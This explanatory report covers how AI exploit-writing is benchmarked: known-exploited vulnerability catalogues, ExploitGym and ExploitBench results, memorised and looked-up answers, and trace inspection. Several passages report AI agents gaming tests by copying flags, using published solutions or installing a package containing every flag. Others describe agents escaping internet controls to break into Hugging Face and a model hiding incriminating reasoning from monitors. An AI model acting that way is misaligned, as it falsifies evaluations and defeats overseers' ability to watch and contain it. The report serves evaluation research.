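# Measuring AI exploit generation and variant analysis, and how far the results carry over to real targets

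## Exploits, known-exploited vulnerabilities and the tests that use them

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone break its security rules, for instance by reading a private file or running commands on another person's machine. An exploit is an input or a program that uses the flaw to do this. Writing exploits has been specialist work for decades, and it is often slow. Since 2024, researchers have been testing whether AI agents, which are language models that act through tools over many steps, can do it. The newest tests use real vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and everyday programs.

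Many of these vulnerabilities have a CVE, a public identifier such as CVE-2026-76519. Software vendors, open-source projects and research groups can all assign one. According to *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a published record needs only the identifier, a prose description and one public reference. A CVE record can therefore show that a flaw exists but contain very little about how to trigger it.

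### From flaw to attack

The flaw with that identifier is in Cisco's Secure Email Gateway, a device that scans a company's mail. According to Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026), the gateway mishandled attachments, so a crafted one could make it write a file outside the intended folder, which is known as path traversal.

Someone studying the flaw would first want a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that triggers the flaw without giving the attacker control. Here that might be an attachment that puts one harmless file in the wrong folder. Next comes a primitive, a partial ability gained on the way to an exploit. In Cisco's case, it is the ability to write files of the attacker's choosing. The exploit uses that ability to run commands as root, the account that controls the whole machine. An attack happens only when somebody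 sends an email carrying the exploit through someone else's gateway, and Cisco learned in October 2026 that such attacks were happening.

Any of these steps can fail. Even a correctly built attachment works only on a gateway where an administrator has switched on the file reputation service and assigned it to a mail policy, and where one component is older than a certain version. A file written where it should not be gives the attacker little if no program ever reads or runs it. The exploit also fails against a customer who has already installed the fix.

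Exploiting a path traversal vulnerability takes fairly few steps. Many of the vulnerabilities in AI tests are errors in how a program handles its memory, and these require many more steps between triggering the flaw and having a working exploit. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) give the example of an overflow of a few bytes, where a program writes slightly past the end of the space it has reserved. Often this only crashes the program. To turn the crash into an exploit, the attacker has to gain the ability to read and write memory that should be out of reach, then use that ability to run code.

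Mitigations stand in the way. A mitigation is a general defence that makes exploitation harder without removing the flaw. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts code and data at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker usually has to leak an address before aiming at anything. A stack canary is a secret value next to the address to which a function will return; an overflow that reaches the address spoils the canary too, and the program can stop in time. A sandbox confines the damage. V8, Google's JavaScript engine, has a sandbox around its own working memory, so an attacker who can corrupt objects inside it still has to find a way out. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *EXPLOITBENCH*, divide the road through V8 into five tiers:

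1. reaching the faulty code;
2. triggering the flaw;
3. building primitives that work inside the sandbox;
4. building primitives that reach the rest of the program's memory;
5. taking control of what the program executes.

An agent can stall on any tier, and knowing which flaw a target has does not help it much. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 automated penetration-testing systems, which attack a computer with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and read more than 1,500 logs of the runs. On a task built around a known CVE, the agents often named the right identifier but could not build a working attack.

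### N-days, zero-days and variants

An n-day is a vulnerability that somebody has already disclosed or patched. A zero-day is one that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. The tests below use n-days because the tester knows the flaw in advance and can tell whether the agent used it.

Some flaws are hard to classify as zero-days or n-days. In November 2026 researchers at Mandiant and Google Cloud disclosed a flaw in Idunno.AntiCsrf, an old security library for websites built on Microsoft's ASP.NET. Help Net Security's *Exploited* (2026) reported that a patch is unlikely because nobody has updated the project for many years. The flaw is an n-day because it has been disclosed, though it resembles a zero-day in having no fix. Disclosure is the relevant criterion for a test of AI agents, since an agent or its training data may contain what people have published about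 the flaw. An attack that comes before a flaw's CVE is also not always a zero-day attack. The security company VulnCheck treats the day a CVE appears as the day of disclosure, but its researcher Patrick Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) that some flaws appear first in a public advisory, then in attacks, and only afterwards in the CVE register.

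Variant analysis means using one known vulnerability to find similar ones elsewhere, or to find that its fix was incomplete. With the Cisco flaw, an analyst might look for other features of the gateway that take file names from incoming mail, or check whether the new version closes every way out of the folder. A new way of attacking the same unpatched flaw does not count as a variant here, although Palo Alto Networks meant this when it warned, in an advisory that Help Net Security quoted, that "variations may exist" which its firewalls cannot yet detect.

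### The catalogues of known-exploited vulnerabilities

Most vulnerabilities never appear in a recorded attack. Since 2021, CISA has listed those that do in its public Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. Under CISA's published criteria as of the end of 2024, an entry needs a CVE ID, reliable evidence that someone has exploited the flaw "in the wild", and a clear remedy. "In the wild" means that someone ran malicious code against a system without its owner's permission and intended the attack to succeed.

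CISA's criteria for this list matter to anyone who builds a test from it. Attempts count as exploitation, even when the target was not vulnerable or was a honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders set up to watch attackers. Scanning, security research and proofs of concept do not count, so an agent's success in a laboratory cannot by itself put a flaw in the catalogue. CISA also does not consider how easy a flaw is to exploit. An entry is therefore good evidence that someone tried to exploit the flaw, but rather weak evidence of how hard the exploit was to write.

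Besides a patch, CISA accepts removing the product as a remedy, which is presumably how Idunno.AntiCsrf qualified. Within about a week of the disclosure, the security company watchTowr had seen attackers probing websites that use the library, and CISA had listed the vulnerability and ordered federal agencies to deal with it by 27 November.

VulnCheck keeps its own catalogue, with broader entry criteria than CISA's. Its *Coverage Criteria* include any vulnerability that someone has publicly reported as exploited in the wild, or that the company's own sensors have detected being exploited. A vulnerability qualifies even if it has no patch or other remedy, or if the maker has abandoned the product. If a vulnerability has no CVE, VulnCheck requests one from the responsible body or assigns one itself. When the catalogue launched, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that it contained everything on CISA's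 list and about 80% more.

Because of the difference in scope, VulnCheck counts more exploited vulnerabilities than CISA. Infosecurity Magazine reports that VulnCheck found first evidence of exploitation for 884 vulnerabilities in 2025, and the magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* gives nearly 500 for the first half of 2026. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 245 entries added to CISA's catalogue in 2025 and 324 between January and 27 November 2026. The catalogue then held roughly 1,800 entries, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV additions by month*. Tests that use "known-exploited vulnerabilities" can therefore draw on quite different populations, depending on whose list the designers used.

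Both lists miss attacks that nobody noticed. Cisco warned that an intruder with root access to its gateway may remove the evidence. A public "exploit" is also not a safe substitute for a list entry. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, describes how VulnCheck's staff review repositories that people post as exploits on GitHub, the code-sharing site. They most often reject a repository because it contains no exploit code.

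CISA's catalogue carries legal weight for US federal agencies. In June 2026 CISA revoked and replaced the order that had created the catalogue but kept the catalogue itself, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. A listing is now one of four factors that decide how fast an agency must patch, along with whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether an attacker can fully automate the exploit, and how much control the exploit gives.

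### The main tests

A test of an AI agent includes a harness and a checker as well as the model. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and limits. Wang and colleagues ran Anthropic's models inside Claude Code and OpenAI's inside Codex CLI, each company's own coding tool, so every score they report reflects both the model and the harness. To try to separate the two effects, Lee and Brumley ran each model with the same six plain tools, then made separate runs with coaching along the way and with the vendor's own tool. The checker is the procedure that determines whether an attempt succeeded. It may look for a crash or for a flag, a secret value that the testers put where only a successful exploit should be able to read it.

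Five tests come up often in arguments about AI and exploits. The oldest is a 2024 study by Fang and colleagues of 15 one-day vulnerabilities (called n-days here). CVE-Bench, from 2025, uses web applications with critical-severity flaws. CyberGym, also from 2025, is far larger, but Lee and Brumley point out that its main condition for success is a crash, so it measures proofs of vulnerability, not exploits. ExploitGym and ExploitBench both date from May 2026.

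| Test | Target | Size | What the agent receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 2024 (history) | Websites, container software and Python packages | 15 vulnerabilities | The CVE description and general tools | Exploiting the described flaw |
| *CVE-Bench*, 2025 (history) | Web applications | 40 vulnerabilities | Access to the vulnerable application in a sandbox | An attack that passes the sandbox's automatic evaluation |
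| CyberGym, 2025 (history) | Open-source programs from 188 projects | 1,507 vulnerabilities | A description of the flaw and the source code from before the fix | An input that triggers the flaw, normally by a crash |
| ExploitGym, 2026 (Wang and colleagues) | 520 tasks in userspace (ordinary programs outside the kernel), 185 in V8, 193 in the Linux kernel | 898 tasks | Source code, compiled programs, a description and an input that triggers the flaw; no patch by default | Capturing a flag by running unauthorised code, plus a second agent's finding that the attempt used the intended flaw |
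| ExploitBench, 2026 (Lee and Brumley) | V8 with its normal mitigations on | 41 vulnerabilities | Source code, compiled programs, a short description and the patch; no triggering input | A grade on 16 capabilities, from reaching the patched code to running arbitrary code |

The published scores on the tests of 2024 and 2025 come from models that newer ones have long since overtaken. Wang and colleagues built ExploitGym partly because leading models were already doing well on many of the older benchmarks. The older tests are still worth knowing because people still quote them and because some of their tasks are still in use. Most of ExploitGym's userspace tasks come from CyberGym's collection.

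### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A score on any of these tests supports only the claim that a particular agent, with particular help and within particular limits, satisfied a particular checker. People often also infer that the agent would succeed against a deployed system, or that such agents will make attackers faster, but each of those claims needs its own evidence.

Test scores don't show how often an agent would succeed against deployed systems, because the tests are easier than real attacks in some ways and harder in others. An agent in ExploitGym starts with the compiled program, the script that launches it and an input that already triggers the flaw, and it can reset the target to a clean state after a failed attempt. An attacker targeting someone else's mail gateway has to find out which version is running and whether the vulnerable service is on, and a clumsy attempt may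 crash the device and alert its owner. Some flaws also require access that a test might provide. The October 2026 flaw in Palo Alto Networks' firewalls, for instance, works only for someone who has already logged in and can reach the management interface over the network. These differences suggest that test scores overstate success on real targets. However, the main ExploitGym runs stopped after two hours on one fixed target, whereas a real attacker can take weeks and search many companies for one with the vulnerable service switched on.

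The claim about speed also requires that attackers can get hold of a capable agent that will do the work. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments under trusted-access programmes with the models' safeguards disabled. Writing the exploit would also have to be what was slowing attackers down, rather than finding targets or deciding which are worth attacking. When CISA (2026) announced its new patching order, it said AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch and exploitation, whereas ExecutiveGov's report on the order described AI as already shrinking that window. Individual cases do not settle whether AI is speeding up exploitation. Attackers were probing sites with Idunno.AntiCsrf within about a week of the disclosure, but anyone can reach that flaw with a single web request and no password, so they may not have needed AI to move that quickly.

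## Choosing the vulnerabilities and ruling out memorised answers

The choice of vulnerabilities affects a test's result. ExploitGym includes three kinds of target, and Wang and colleagues reported results for each separately. The table shows their May 2026 figures for the two strongest agents they tested, with two hours per task and the targets' mitigations switched off.

| Target | Tasks | Solved by Claude Mythos Preview | Solved by GPT-5.5 |
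|---|---|---|---|
| Userspace programs | 520 | 107 (21%) | 71 (14%) |
| V8 | 185 | 38 (21%) | 27 (15%) |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 (6%) | 22 (11%) |
| All | 898 | 157 (17%) | 120 (13%) |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came first overall, but only about a fifth of the tasks concern the kernel. On a test of kernel vulnerabilities alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would have won, scoring 22 to Mythos Preview's 12.

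How a flaw was found also matters. Some of the V8 tasks come from bugs that people reported to Google. Others come from ClusterFuzz, Google's fuzzing system, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and records the ones that make it fail. The agents did better on the flaws that people had reported. Wang and colleagues think this is because human reports tend to concern serious bugs that are clearly useful to an attacker, whereas many of the crashes a fuzzer finds are shallow. A benchmark with more human-reported bugs would therefore produce higher scores for the same agents.

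### Samples of known-exploited vulnerabilities

Drawing test vulnerabilities from a KEV catalogue raises an agent's score, because vulnerabilities that nobody can exploit rarely get onto the list. A few might, since CISA counts failed attempts. A defender might still reasonably prefer such a test, because attackers have already shown an interest in everything on the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of every 100 newly disclosed vulnerabilities are exploitable in practice and that an agent can exploit half of those. It might score about 50% on a KEV sample and 2.5% on a random sample of new CVEs. Both figures would be correct, but quoting the first as the agent's success rate on "real vulnerabilities" would overstate its success on new CVEs by a factor of 20.

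Known-exploited vulnerabilities are also more likely to have public exploits, which may be in a model's training data. ExploitGym's kernel tasks show the trade-off on a small scale. Some come from kernelCTF, a Google programme to which researchers submit kernel exploits. Each of these has a working exploit and a detailed write-up, so the tester knows that the task can be solved, but the model may have been trained on the solution. Wang and colleagues cut each exploit down to an input that only triggers the flaw, and removed the exploitation details from the description. This keeps the solution out of the agent's task files, but it may still be in the training data. The other kernel tasks come from syzbot, a service that fuzzes the kernel and supplies only a small program that triggers the flaw. These tasks may have no exploit to memorise, but the tester also can't be sure that one is possible.

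ExploitGym's designers took the userspace tasks from 161 open-source projects that Google fuzzes, the V8 tasks from the Chromium browser's public bug tracker, and the kernel tasks from kernelCTF and syzbot. They did not start from a KEV catalogue. Open-source software is convenient because a tester can rebuild the faulty version, switch single defences on and off, and package the program with everything it needs in a container that restarts in the same state every time. Wang and colleagues list Windows, iOS and Android among the targets they do not cover.

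Some of the flaws that attackers use are in products that are hard to test this way, such as Cisco's mail gateway and Palo Alto Networks' firewalls, which are closed appliances. To run an agent against one, a tester would need the old software version, a licence and perhaps the hardware, and could not recompile the program with a defence turned off. These difficulties probably help explain where researchers run their tests. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 evaluation benchmarks. Twelve run in simulated labs, seven use hacking-competition puzzles and none uses a live target.

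A designer who starts from a KEV catalogue will therefore keep only the entries that fit in a container, which probably means more web applications and open-source libraries and fewer firewalls. The designer should report how many entries were dropped and why. Losses are large even with open-source targets. Wang and colleagues collected 403 candidate V8 vulnerabilities and kept 185 after checking them. It would also help to run the same agents on vulnerabilities in the same products that are not in any KEV catalogue. The difference between the two scores would give some idea of how much the selection affects the results.

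Designers also have to remove tasks that are too easy. Wang and colleagues left out programs such as mruby, an interpreter for the Ruby language, because anyone who can supply a script to them can already run commands without exploiting a memory error. They also removed the V8 test program's functions for reading files and running system commands. Otherwise, an agent could have collected many flags without exploiting anything.

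### Tasks that may have no solution

At the other extreme, some flaws may be impossible to exploit. A fuzzer can find an input that reliably crashes a program but that an attacker could not use to do anything more. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of ExploitGym's vulnerabilities may be like this. Writing exploits for all 898 tasks would be extremely hard, so they don't have a known exploit for every task and can't say how many are solvable.

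This affects how to read the current scores. The following figures come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its new model. GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's previous leading model for security work, and the two Claude models are Anthropic's.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% | – | 70% |
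| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 39.0% | 5.5% | – | – |

OpenAI tested what Astra can do without its product safeguards, and each figure is a model's best result at any effort level. The generally released version of Astra refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results.

A score of 42.4% on ExploitGym's 898 tasks means about 381 solved. It is unclear how many of the other 517 can be solved. OpenAI counted 198 tasks that no model had ever solved in its internal evaluations, despite many attempts. The count appears in its technical report on a July 2026 incident in which agents under test got past the controls on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Excluding those 198 tasks leaves 700, and solving 381 of them would be a score of 54%.

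If the two figures are comparable and the 700 solutions were all genuine, Astra's success rate on the solvable tasks is between 42% (if all 198 unsolved tasks are solvable) and 54% (if none are). But the two figures may come from different settings. The count of 198 pools many attempts by several models, whereas 42.4% is one model's score, and OpenAI may have used different time limits, tools or mitigations for each. Astra may also have solved some of the 198 by the time of its launch, in which case the 381 would include tasks that are not among the 700, and dividing 381 by 700 would be wrong.

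Tasks that no agent has solved yet may still be solvable. In May, the runs by Wang and colleagues, some of which lasted six hours, solved 239 different tasks in total. If OpenAI's models have solved 700, at least 461 of those were tasks that no agent solved in the May runs. A looser standard of success in OpenAI's count may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Agents will probably solve some of the remaining 198 too.

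One of the V8 tasks shows that a flaw can look unexploitable when it isn't. The input supplied with it crashed only a version of V8 built for debugging and produced a harmless error message on the normal version. Wang and colleagues describe how GPT-5.4 worked out the cause of the crash, changed the input and eventually ran its own code on the normal version, although it failed once they had switched the mitigations back on. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they had judged a flaw to be unexploitable. They may have been right on some tasks, and knowing that would help defenders decide what to patch first, but the benchmark doesn't score such judgements.

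Two models rank the same whichever denominator is used, as long as it is the same for both. Dividing by 700 instead of 898 raises Sol's score from 30% to 39% and leaves Astra's lead proportionally the same. The denominator matters when people treat a score as an absolute measure, such as "AI can exploit fewer than half of known vulnerabilities", or compare percentages from different reports. The blog post *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* gives ExploitGym 869 tasks instead of 898, which may be a mistake or reflect a different version. Reporting raw counts and listing the tasks that nobody has solved would prevent most of this confusion.

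Astra now scores 100% on ExploitBench, so an agent can clearly complete the benchmark's tasks, but the benchmark can no longer show whether a later model is better. Because the vulnerabilities are public, a perfect score also raises the suspicion that the model had seen the answers.

### Memorised and looked-up answers

A test is contaminated when its answers are in the model's training data or the model can find them during the test. For a published vulnerability, the answer might be a complete exploit or an article that explains the main steps. Whether contamination spoils a test depends on what the test is for. An attacker can use a working exploit whether the model remembered it or worked it out. But a memorised exploit is poor evidence of how the model would handle a newly disclosed flaw that nobody has written about yet, and most people who ask whether AI will speed up attacks want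 to know how it would handle such flaws.

Some of the clearest experiments on contamination use capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, in which players solve security puzzles to find hidden flags. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) compared agents' performance on NYU CTF Bench, a collection of puzzles from competitions held between 2017 and 2023, with their performance in five live competitions in 2025, where nobody had published solutions yet. The agents competed through a single team account. The researchers' software tracked each agent's progress separately, so that one agent's success did not close a puzzle to the others. It passed on only the first correct flag for each puzzle, to minimise the effect on the human teams' ranking.

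The agents solved 14.4% of the old puzzles and 6.3% of the live ones. All six combinations of model and agent program did better on the old puzzles, most by a factor of two or more. Many of the old puzzles had public solutions well before the models' training data ended, so memorisation could plausibly explain the gap. Alternatively, the live puzzles may have been harder. Lee and colleagues checked this using ratings from CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, and found the two sets broadly comparable. But these ratings apply to whole competitions, not single puzzles, and they acknowledge that they can't separate difficulty from contamination. The numbers are also small. The percentages are consistent with a total of 176 live puzzles, of which the best combination solved 17 and the weakest nine, and nobody can repeat a live competition to reduce the error.

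In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues instructed the agent in its prompt not to use any pre-trained knowledge of the puzzle and to rely on its own reasoning. The number of solutions on the old puzzles fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They take this as a sign that a good part of the original success came from remembered solutions. The result is suggestive, but the real effect of memory could be larger or smaller than the drop, because the model still has any solutions it memorised and may, in trying to obey the instruction, also hold back general knowledge that it could properly have used.

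The evidence on looked-up answers is much stronger, because the logs record what the agents did. When Lee and colleagues gave one agent program, D-CIPHER, a web search tool, its success rate on the old puzzles rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, which corresponds to a rise from 68 to 130 solutions across 180 puzzles and three models. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts. In 63 of them the agent copied a flag from elsewhere, and in the other eight it found and used a published solution. In one run the agent installed a software package made for users of the benchmark, which contained every flag, and read off the one it needed. The 71 attempts could account for the whole gain of 62 solutions, although some may have involved puzzles the agent would have solved anyway.

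People confuse recalling a memorised answer with looking it up. He et al. describe the 71 cases in their survey as "memorization events", but they were attempts to get the answer from outside during the test. The difference matters because a tester can stop most look-ups by cutting off web access, but this doesn't stop a model from recalling an answer it has memorised.

The experiments used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have long since overtaken all three, so the percentages don't show what agents can do now. The size of the gap may also have changed, since a newer model might have memorised more solutions but need them less.

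### What the usual remedies leave open

The simplest way to rule out memorised answers is to use only vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training data ended. For example, ClusterFuzz reported the V8 flaw that GPT-5.4 exploited in October 2025, after that model's cut-off date. But testers usually have to rely on the cut-off date the developer gives, and developers may go on training a model with newer material after the main data collection. The right date for the vulnerability isn't always clear either. In an open-source project, the fix, often with a test that triggers the flaw, may be public before anyone has assigned a CVE. Vulnerabilities that became public after one model's cut-off date may also appear in its successor's training data, and there may be no large set on which two models with different cut-off dates can be compared fairly.

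Another approach is to use tasks whose solutions are private or do not exist. Wang and colleagues point out that their lack of complete exploits helps here, since a model can't easily memorise what nobody has published. ExploitGym also creates a new flag for each environment, so a flag copied from an earlier run is useless, whereas the competition puzzles in NYU CTF Bench have fixed flags. A remembered exploit would still work, however, because it would fetch the new flag. Without solutions, it is also impossible to say how many tasks are solvable. A tester could commission private exploits to find out, but this is expensive, and the exploits stay private only until somebody publishes or leaks them.

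Cutting off the web stops agents from looking up answers but makes the test less realistic. Competition players routinely search for similar problems and techniques, and a real attacker would do the same with a new CVE. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that banning search would prevent a proper evaluation of what agents can do. As a compromise, testers could give every agent the same saved collection of documents, with pages about the test's own vulnerabilities removed. They would have to remove those pages carefully and keep agents from using anything outside the collection. The Hugging Face incident happened during tests that were supposed to keep agents off the open internet, so testers can't assume that a ban has held without checking the logs.

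### Inspecting the agent's trace

A trace records an agent's commands, the replies it received and usually the text of its reasoning. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) used traces to determine where each flag came from. They ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 puzzles from four CTF benchmarks, for a total of 1,435 attempts.

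Their method puts the steps of a run in order and labels each one by its part in an attack, such as gathering information or exploiting the target. It then finds the first real attack on the target and the first appearance of the flag. If the flag appears in the target's output after a real attack, the success counts as backed by execution. If it appears there with no attack before it, the flag was probably already exposed. A flag from an outside website counts as looked up. In 127 runs, the flag appeared only in the model's reasoning, and human reviewers decided whether the model had calculated it from what it had seen or produced it in some other way.

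Two AI models labelled the runs separately. To check the labels, security researchers judged a sample of 92 runs without seeing the verdicts. They agreed on 93.5% of the runs labelled as genuine attacks and 86.7% of those labelled as having no real attack. This agreement is good, but there is still enough error to obscure small differences between agents.

The 1,056 recovered flags divided as follows:

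| How the agent got the flag | Share of flags |
|---|---|
| It carried out an attack on the target | 72.9% |
| It calculated the flag, with no attack in the trace | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

The last row covers 171 flags. In 151 cases, the flag was exposed and the agent simply read it. Only 17 involved memory or an outside look-up, less than 2% of all recovered flags. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was meant to examine, remarked that the puzzle was "well-known" and gave the right flag anyway. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach its target and found the organisers' published solution.

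Milner and colleagues' count of remembered flags is a minimum, so memory may be a bigger problem, relative to faulty puzzles, than their results suggest. A trace reveals memory only when the agent states the flag without doing the work. If a model remembers how somebody else solved a puzzle, writes the same script and runs it, the trace looks much like that of a model that worked everything out, and they would count the flag as backed by execution. This gap is serious for exploits, because a model would remember an exploit as a script to write and run.

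ExploitGym has a similar weakness. Its second agent reads the trace and is supposed to reject a run that merely reproduces a known public exploit. Wang and colleagues found close agreement between its verdicts and those of human experts on 58 runs, but the experts judged only whether the exploit used the intended flaw. The comparison is therefore no evidence that the agent can recognise a memorised exploit.

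Trace inspection may also get harder as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The clearest evidence comes from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, so the finding may not apply to ordinary benchmark runs. Still, if a model writes less down, reviewers have less chance of finding signs that it memorised a vulnerability.

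Reading the traces is worthwhile despite these limits. When Milner and colleagues counted only flags backed by execution, every model's score fell by between 17.4% and 22.6%, and the order of the models changed somewhat. The share of flags with neither an attack nor a calculation behind them ranged from 8.6% on one benchmark to 31.0% on Cybench, where agents also recovered the fewest flags, so a hard benchmark does not necessarily give clean results. There also seems to be no easy substitute for reading the traces. A simple search for suspicious commands picked out 28.2% of the flags backed by execution and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it could not tell them apart.

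All of this comes from competition puzzles, and the proportions may differ for real vulnerabilities. ExploitGym keeps its flags where only code with special privileges can read them, so an agent should rarely find one exposed. It can still reach the flag through a flaw other than the intended one.

### OpenAI's test on recent vulnerabilities

OpenAI acknowledged the concern that Astra's exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected its results, and built an internal test using vulnerabilities from the three months before the launch. On this test, which it calls ExploitBench (June–August 2026), Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, compared with 100% and 78.5% on the original ExploitBench.

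The drop may not show how much of the old scores came from memory, because several other things may have changed along with the age of the vulnerabilities. The grading may differ, since the original ExploitBench gives partial credit, whereas OpenAI describes the results of the new test as rates of arbitrary code execution. A model that regularly gets most of the way and then stalls could score well on the first measure and close to zero on the second. If OpenAI kept the partial credit for the old set, that might account for much of Sol's drop. The newer software may also have better defences, and the new set may contain flaws that nobody can exploit.

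The 39.0% is more informative by itself. If Astra's training data ended before June, the model can't have memorised exploits for vulnerabilities that became public afterwards, so it must have built them from general knowledge and whatever the test supplied. This is better evidence of skill than the perfect score on the old set. OpenAI also reports that Astra found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities during the test, which can't have had published solutions. That supports the same conclusion, though it's unclear whether those attempts should count as exploits of the vulnerabilities Astra was given.

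The gap between the two models is also much wider on the new set. Astra's score is about 1.3 times Sol's on the original ExploitBench and seven times Sol's on the recent vulnerabilities. The old test may have been too easy to separate them, since no model can score above 100%. Alternatively, more of Sol's old score than Astra's may have come from memorised answers. The published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

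Because the test is internal, outsiders can't run it on other companies' models or examine how OpenAI chose the vulnerabilities. Publishing it would allow both, but the vulnerabilities and any exploits for them would then be available as training data for the next generation of models. A test of this kind has to be rebuilt every few months with new vulnerabilities, and each new set may be harder or easier than the last. Running the older models again on every new set, as OpenAI did with Sol, would at least mean that the models within each round face the same tasks.

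## Setting what the agent is told and which version it attacks

Keeping the answers out of a model's memory is of limited use unless the tester also controls how much of the answer the agent receives at the start. One agent may get only the address of a web application, while another gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The second agent has much less to do, though both tests might be called "exploiting a known vulnerability".

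The table lists five starting points, from the least help to the most.

| What the agent receives | Attacker in the same position | Work left to do |
|---|---|---|
| The target only | Someone looking for an undisclosed flaw, or who does not know which disclosed flaws the target has | Find a flaw, trigger it and build the exploit |
| The advisory text | Someone who reads a new CVE record or a vendor's notice | Locate the flaw from its description, trigger it and build the exploit |
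| The patch | Someone who compares the software before and after a fix | Work out what the fix prevents, trigger the flaw and build the exploit |
| A proof of vulnerability | Someone who has a bug report or a fuzzer's output | Build the exploit |
| A full write-up or working exploit | Someone who copies a published attack | Adapt it to the target |

The order is only approximate. A patch may point to the exact faulty line, while a triggering input may reveal little about the cause. A patch also takes more work to interpret for a closed product, where it is a new compiled file, than for an open-source program, where it is a readable change to the source code. Anthropic has tested its models on both kinds, using patches for Firefox and the Windows kernel.

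### The CVE description and the 87% figure

The best-known comparison of an agent's performance with and without vulnerability descriptions is now mainly of historical interest. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 vulnerabilities in open-source software. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when given their published descriptions, but only one (7%) without the descriptions.

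The 87% is the share of vulnerabilities the agent exploited in at least one of five runs. A single run succeeded 40% of the time, so the headline figure is more than twice the success rate someone would see if they ran the agent once on each vulnerability.

Without the description, the agent tested by Fang and colleagues identified the right vulnerability in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. The description may therefore have helped with the exploit as well as the search, perhaps by naming the vulnerable page or input field, though five cases are too few to be sure. This complicates their conclusion that the agent was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them.

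Within the month, Rohlf (2024) rejected the paper's conclusions in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. He described the dataset as small and mostly made up of web software flaws, such as cross-site scripting and SQL injection. This limits what the result can show about harder targets. Lee and Brumley argue that exploiting a web application is essentially a single step, because the attacker either gets the secret data or doesn't, whereas someone attacking a browser engine has to build one ability on top of another.

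Eleven of the 15 vulnerabilities became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of those, so memory can't explain most of its success. But the agent could also search the web. If somebody had already posted a write-up or an exploit, the agent could have found it and started with much more than the CVE description. Ruling this out would require the logs of its searches. The comparison with vulnerability scanners, which scored 0%, is also weak. The two scanners could not run on several of the targets, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the scanners can't exploit flaws autonomously.

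People still quote the 87% without these details. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the study and gives the figure, but omits the number of vulnerabilities, the five runs and the 7%. The study's design is still worth copying because it used the same agent and targets throughout and changed only what the agent was told.

CVE-Bench, the 2025 benchmark of 40 vulnerabilities in web applications, tests agents with and without a description of the flaw. In its "zero-day" setting the agent gets only the application and a goal, and in its "one-day" setting it also gets the description. The best agents of the time exploited up to 13% of the vulnerabilities, according to Lee and Brumley. All the flaws have CVEs, so "zero-day" here refers only to what the agent is told. The follow-up to the GPT-4 study used the term in a similar way. Its abstract,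 reproduced in Schneier's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, defines zero-days as vulnerabilities "unknown to the agent ahead of time" and reports that single agents did poorly on them but that teams of agents could exploit some.

### A patch or a triggering input

ExploitGym gives the agent a proof of vulnerability but by default no patch, whereas ExploitBench does the opposite.

For V8, at least, the difference is smaller than it looks, because an agent in ExploitBench may find in the patch much the same triggering input that an agent in ExploitGym receives as a separate file. Developers who fix a flaw in V8 often add a test that triggers it, so that they will notice if it comes back. Lee and Brumley considered removing these tests from the ExploitBench patches but left each patch whole. For the ExploitGym V8 tasks that come from ClusterFuzz, Wang and colleagues used tests of the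 same kind as the triggering inputs, because Google keeps the fuzzer's own inputs private.

In ExploitBench, models still had difficulty triggering some flaws after reading the patch. Each of the nine models reached the patched code for at least 38 of the 41 vulnerabilities, a step that mostly required reading the patch. But in three runs per vulnerability, GPT-5.5 triggered only 27 of them, and Claude Opus 4.7 triggered 24. Flaws in V8's just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine code as the program runs, were especially hard to trigger visibly because the wrong code they produce often doesn't cause a crash.

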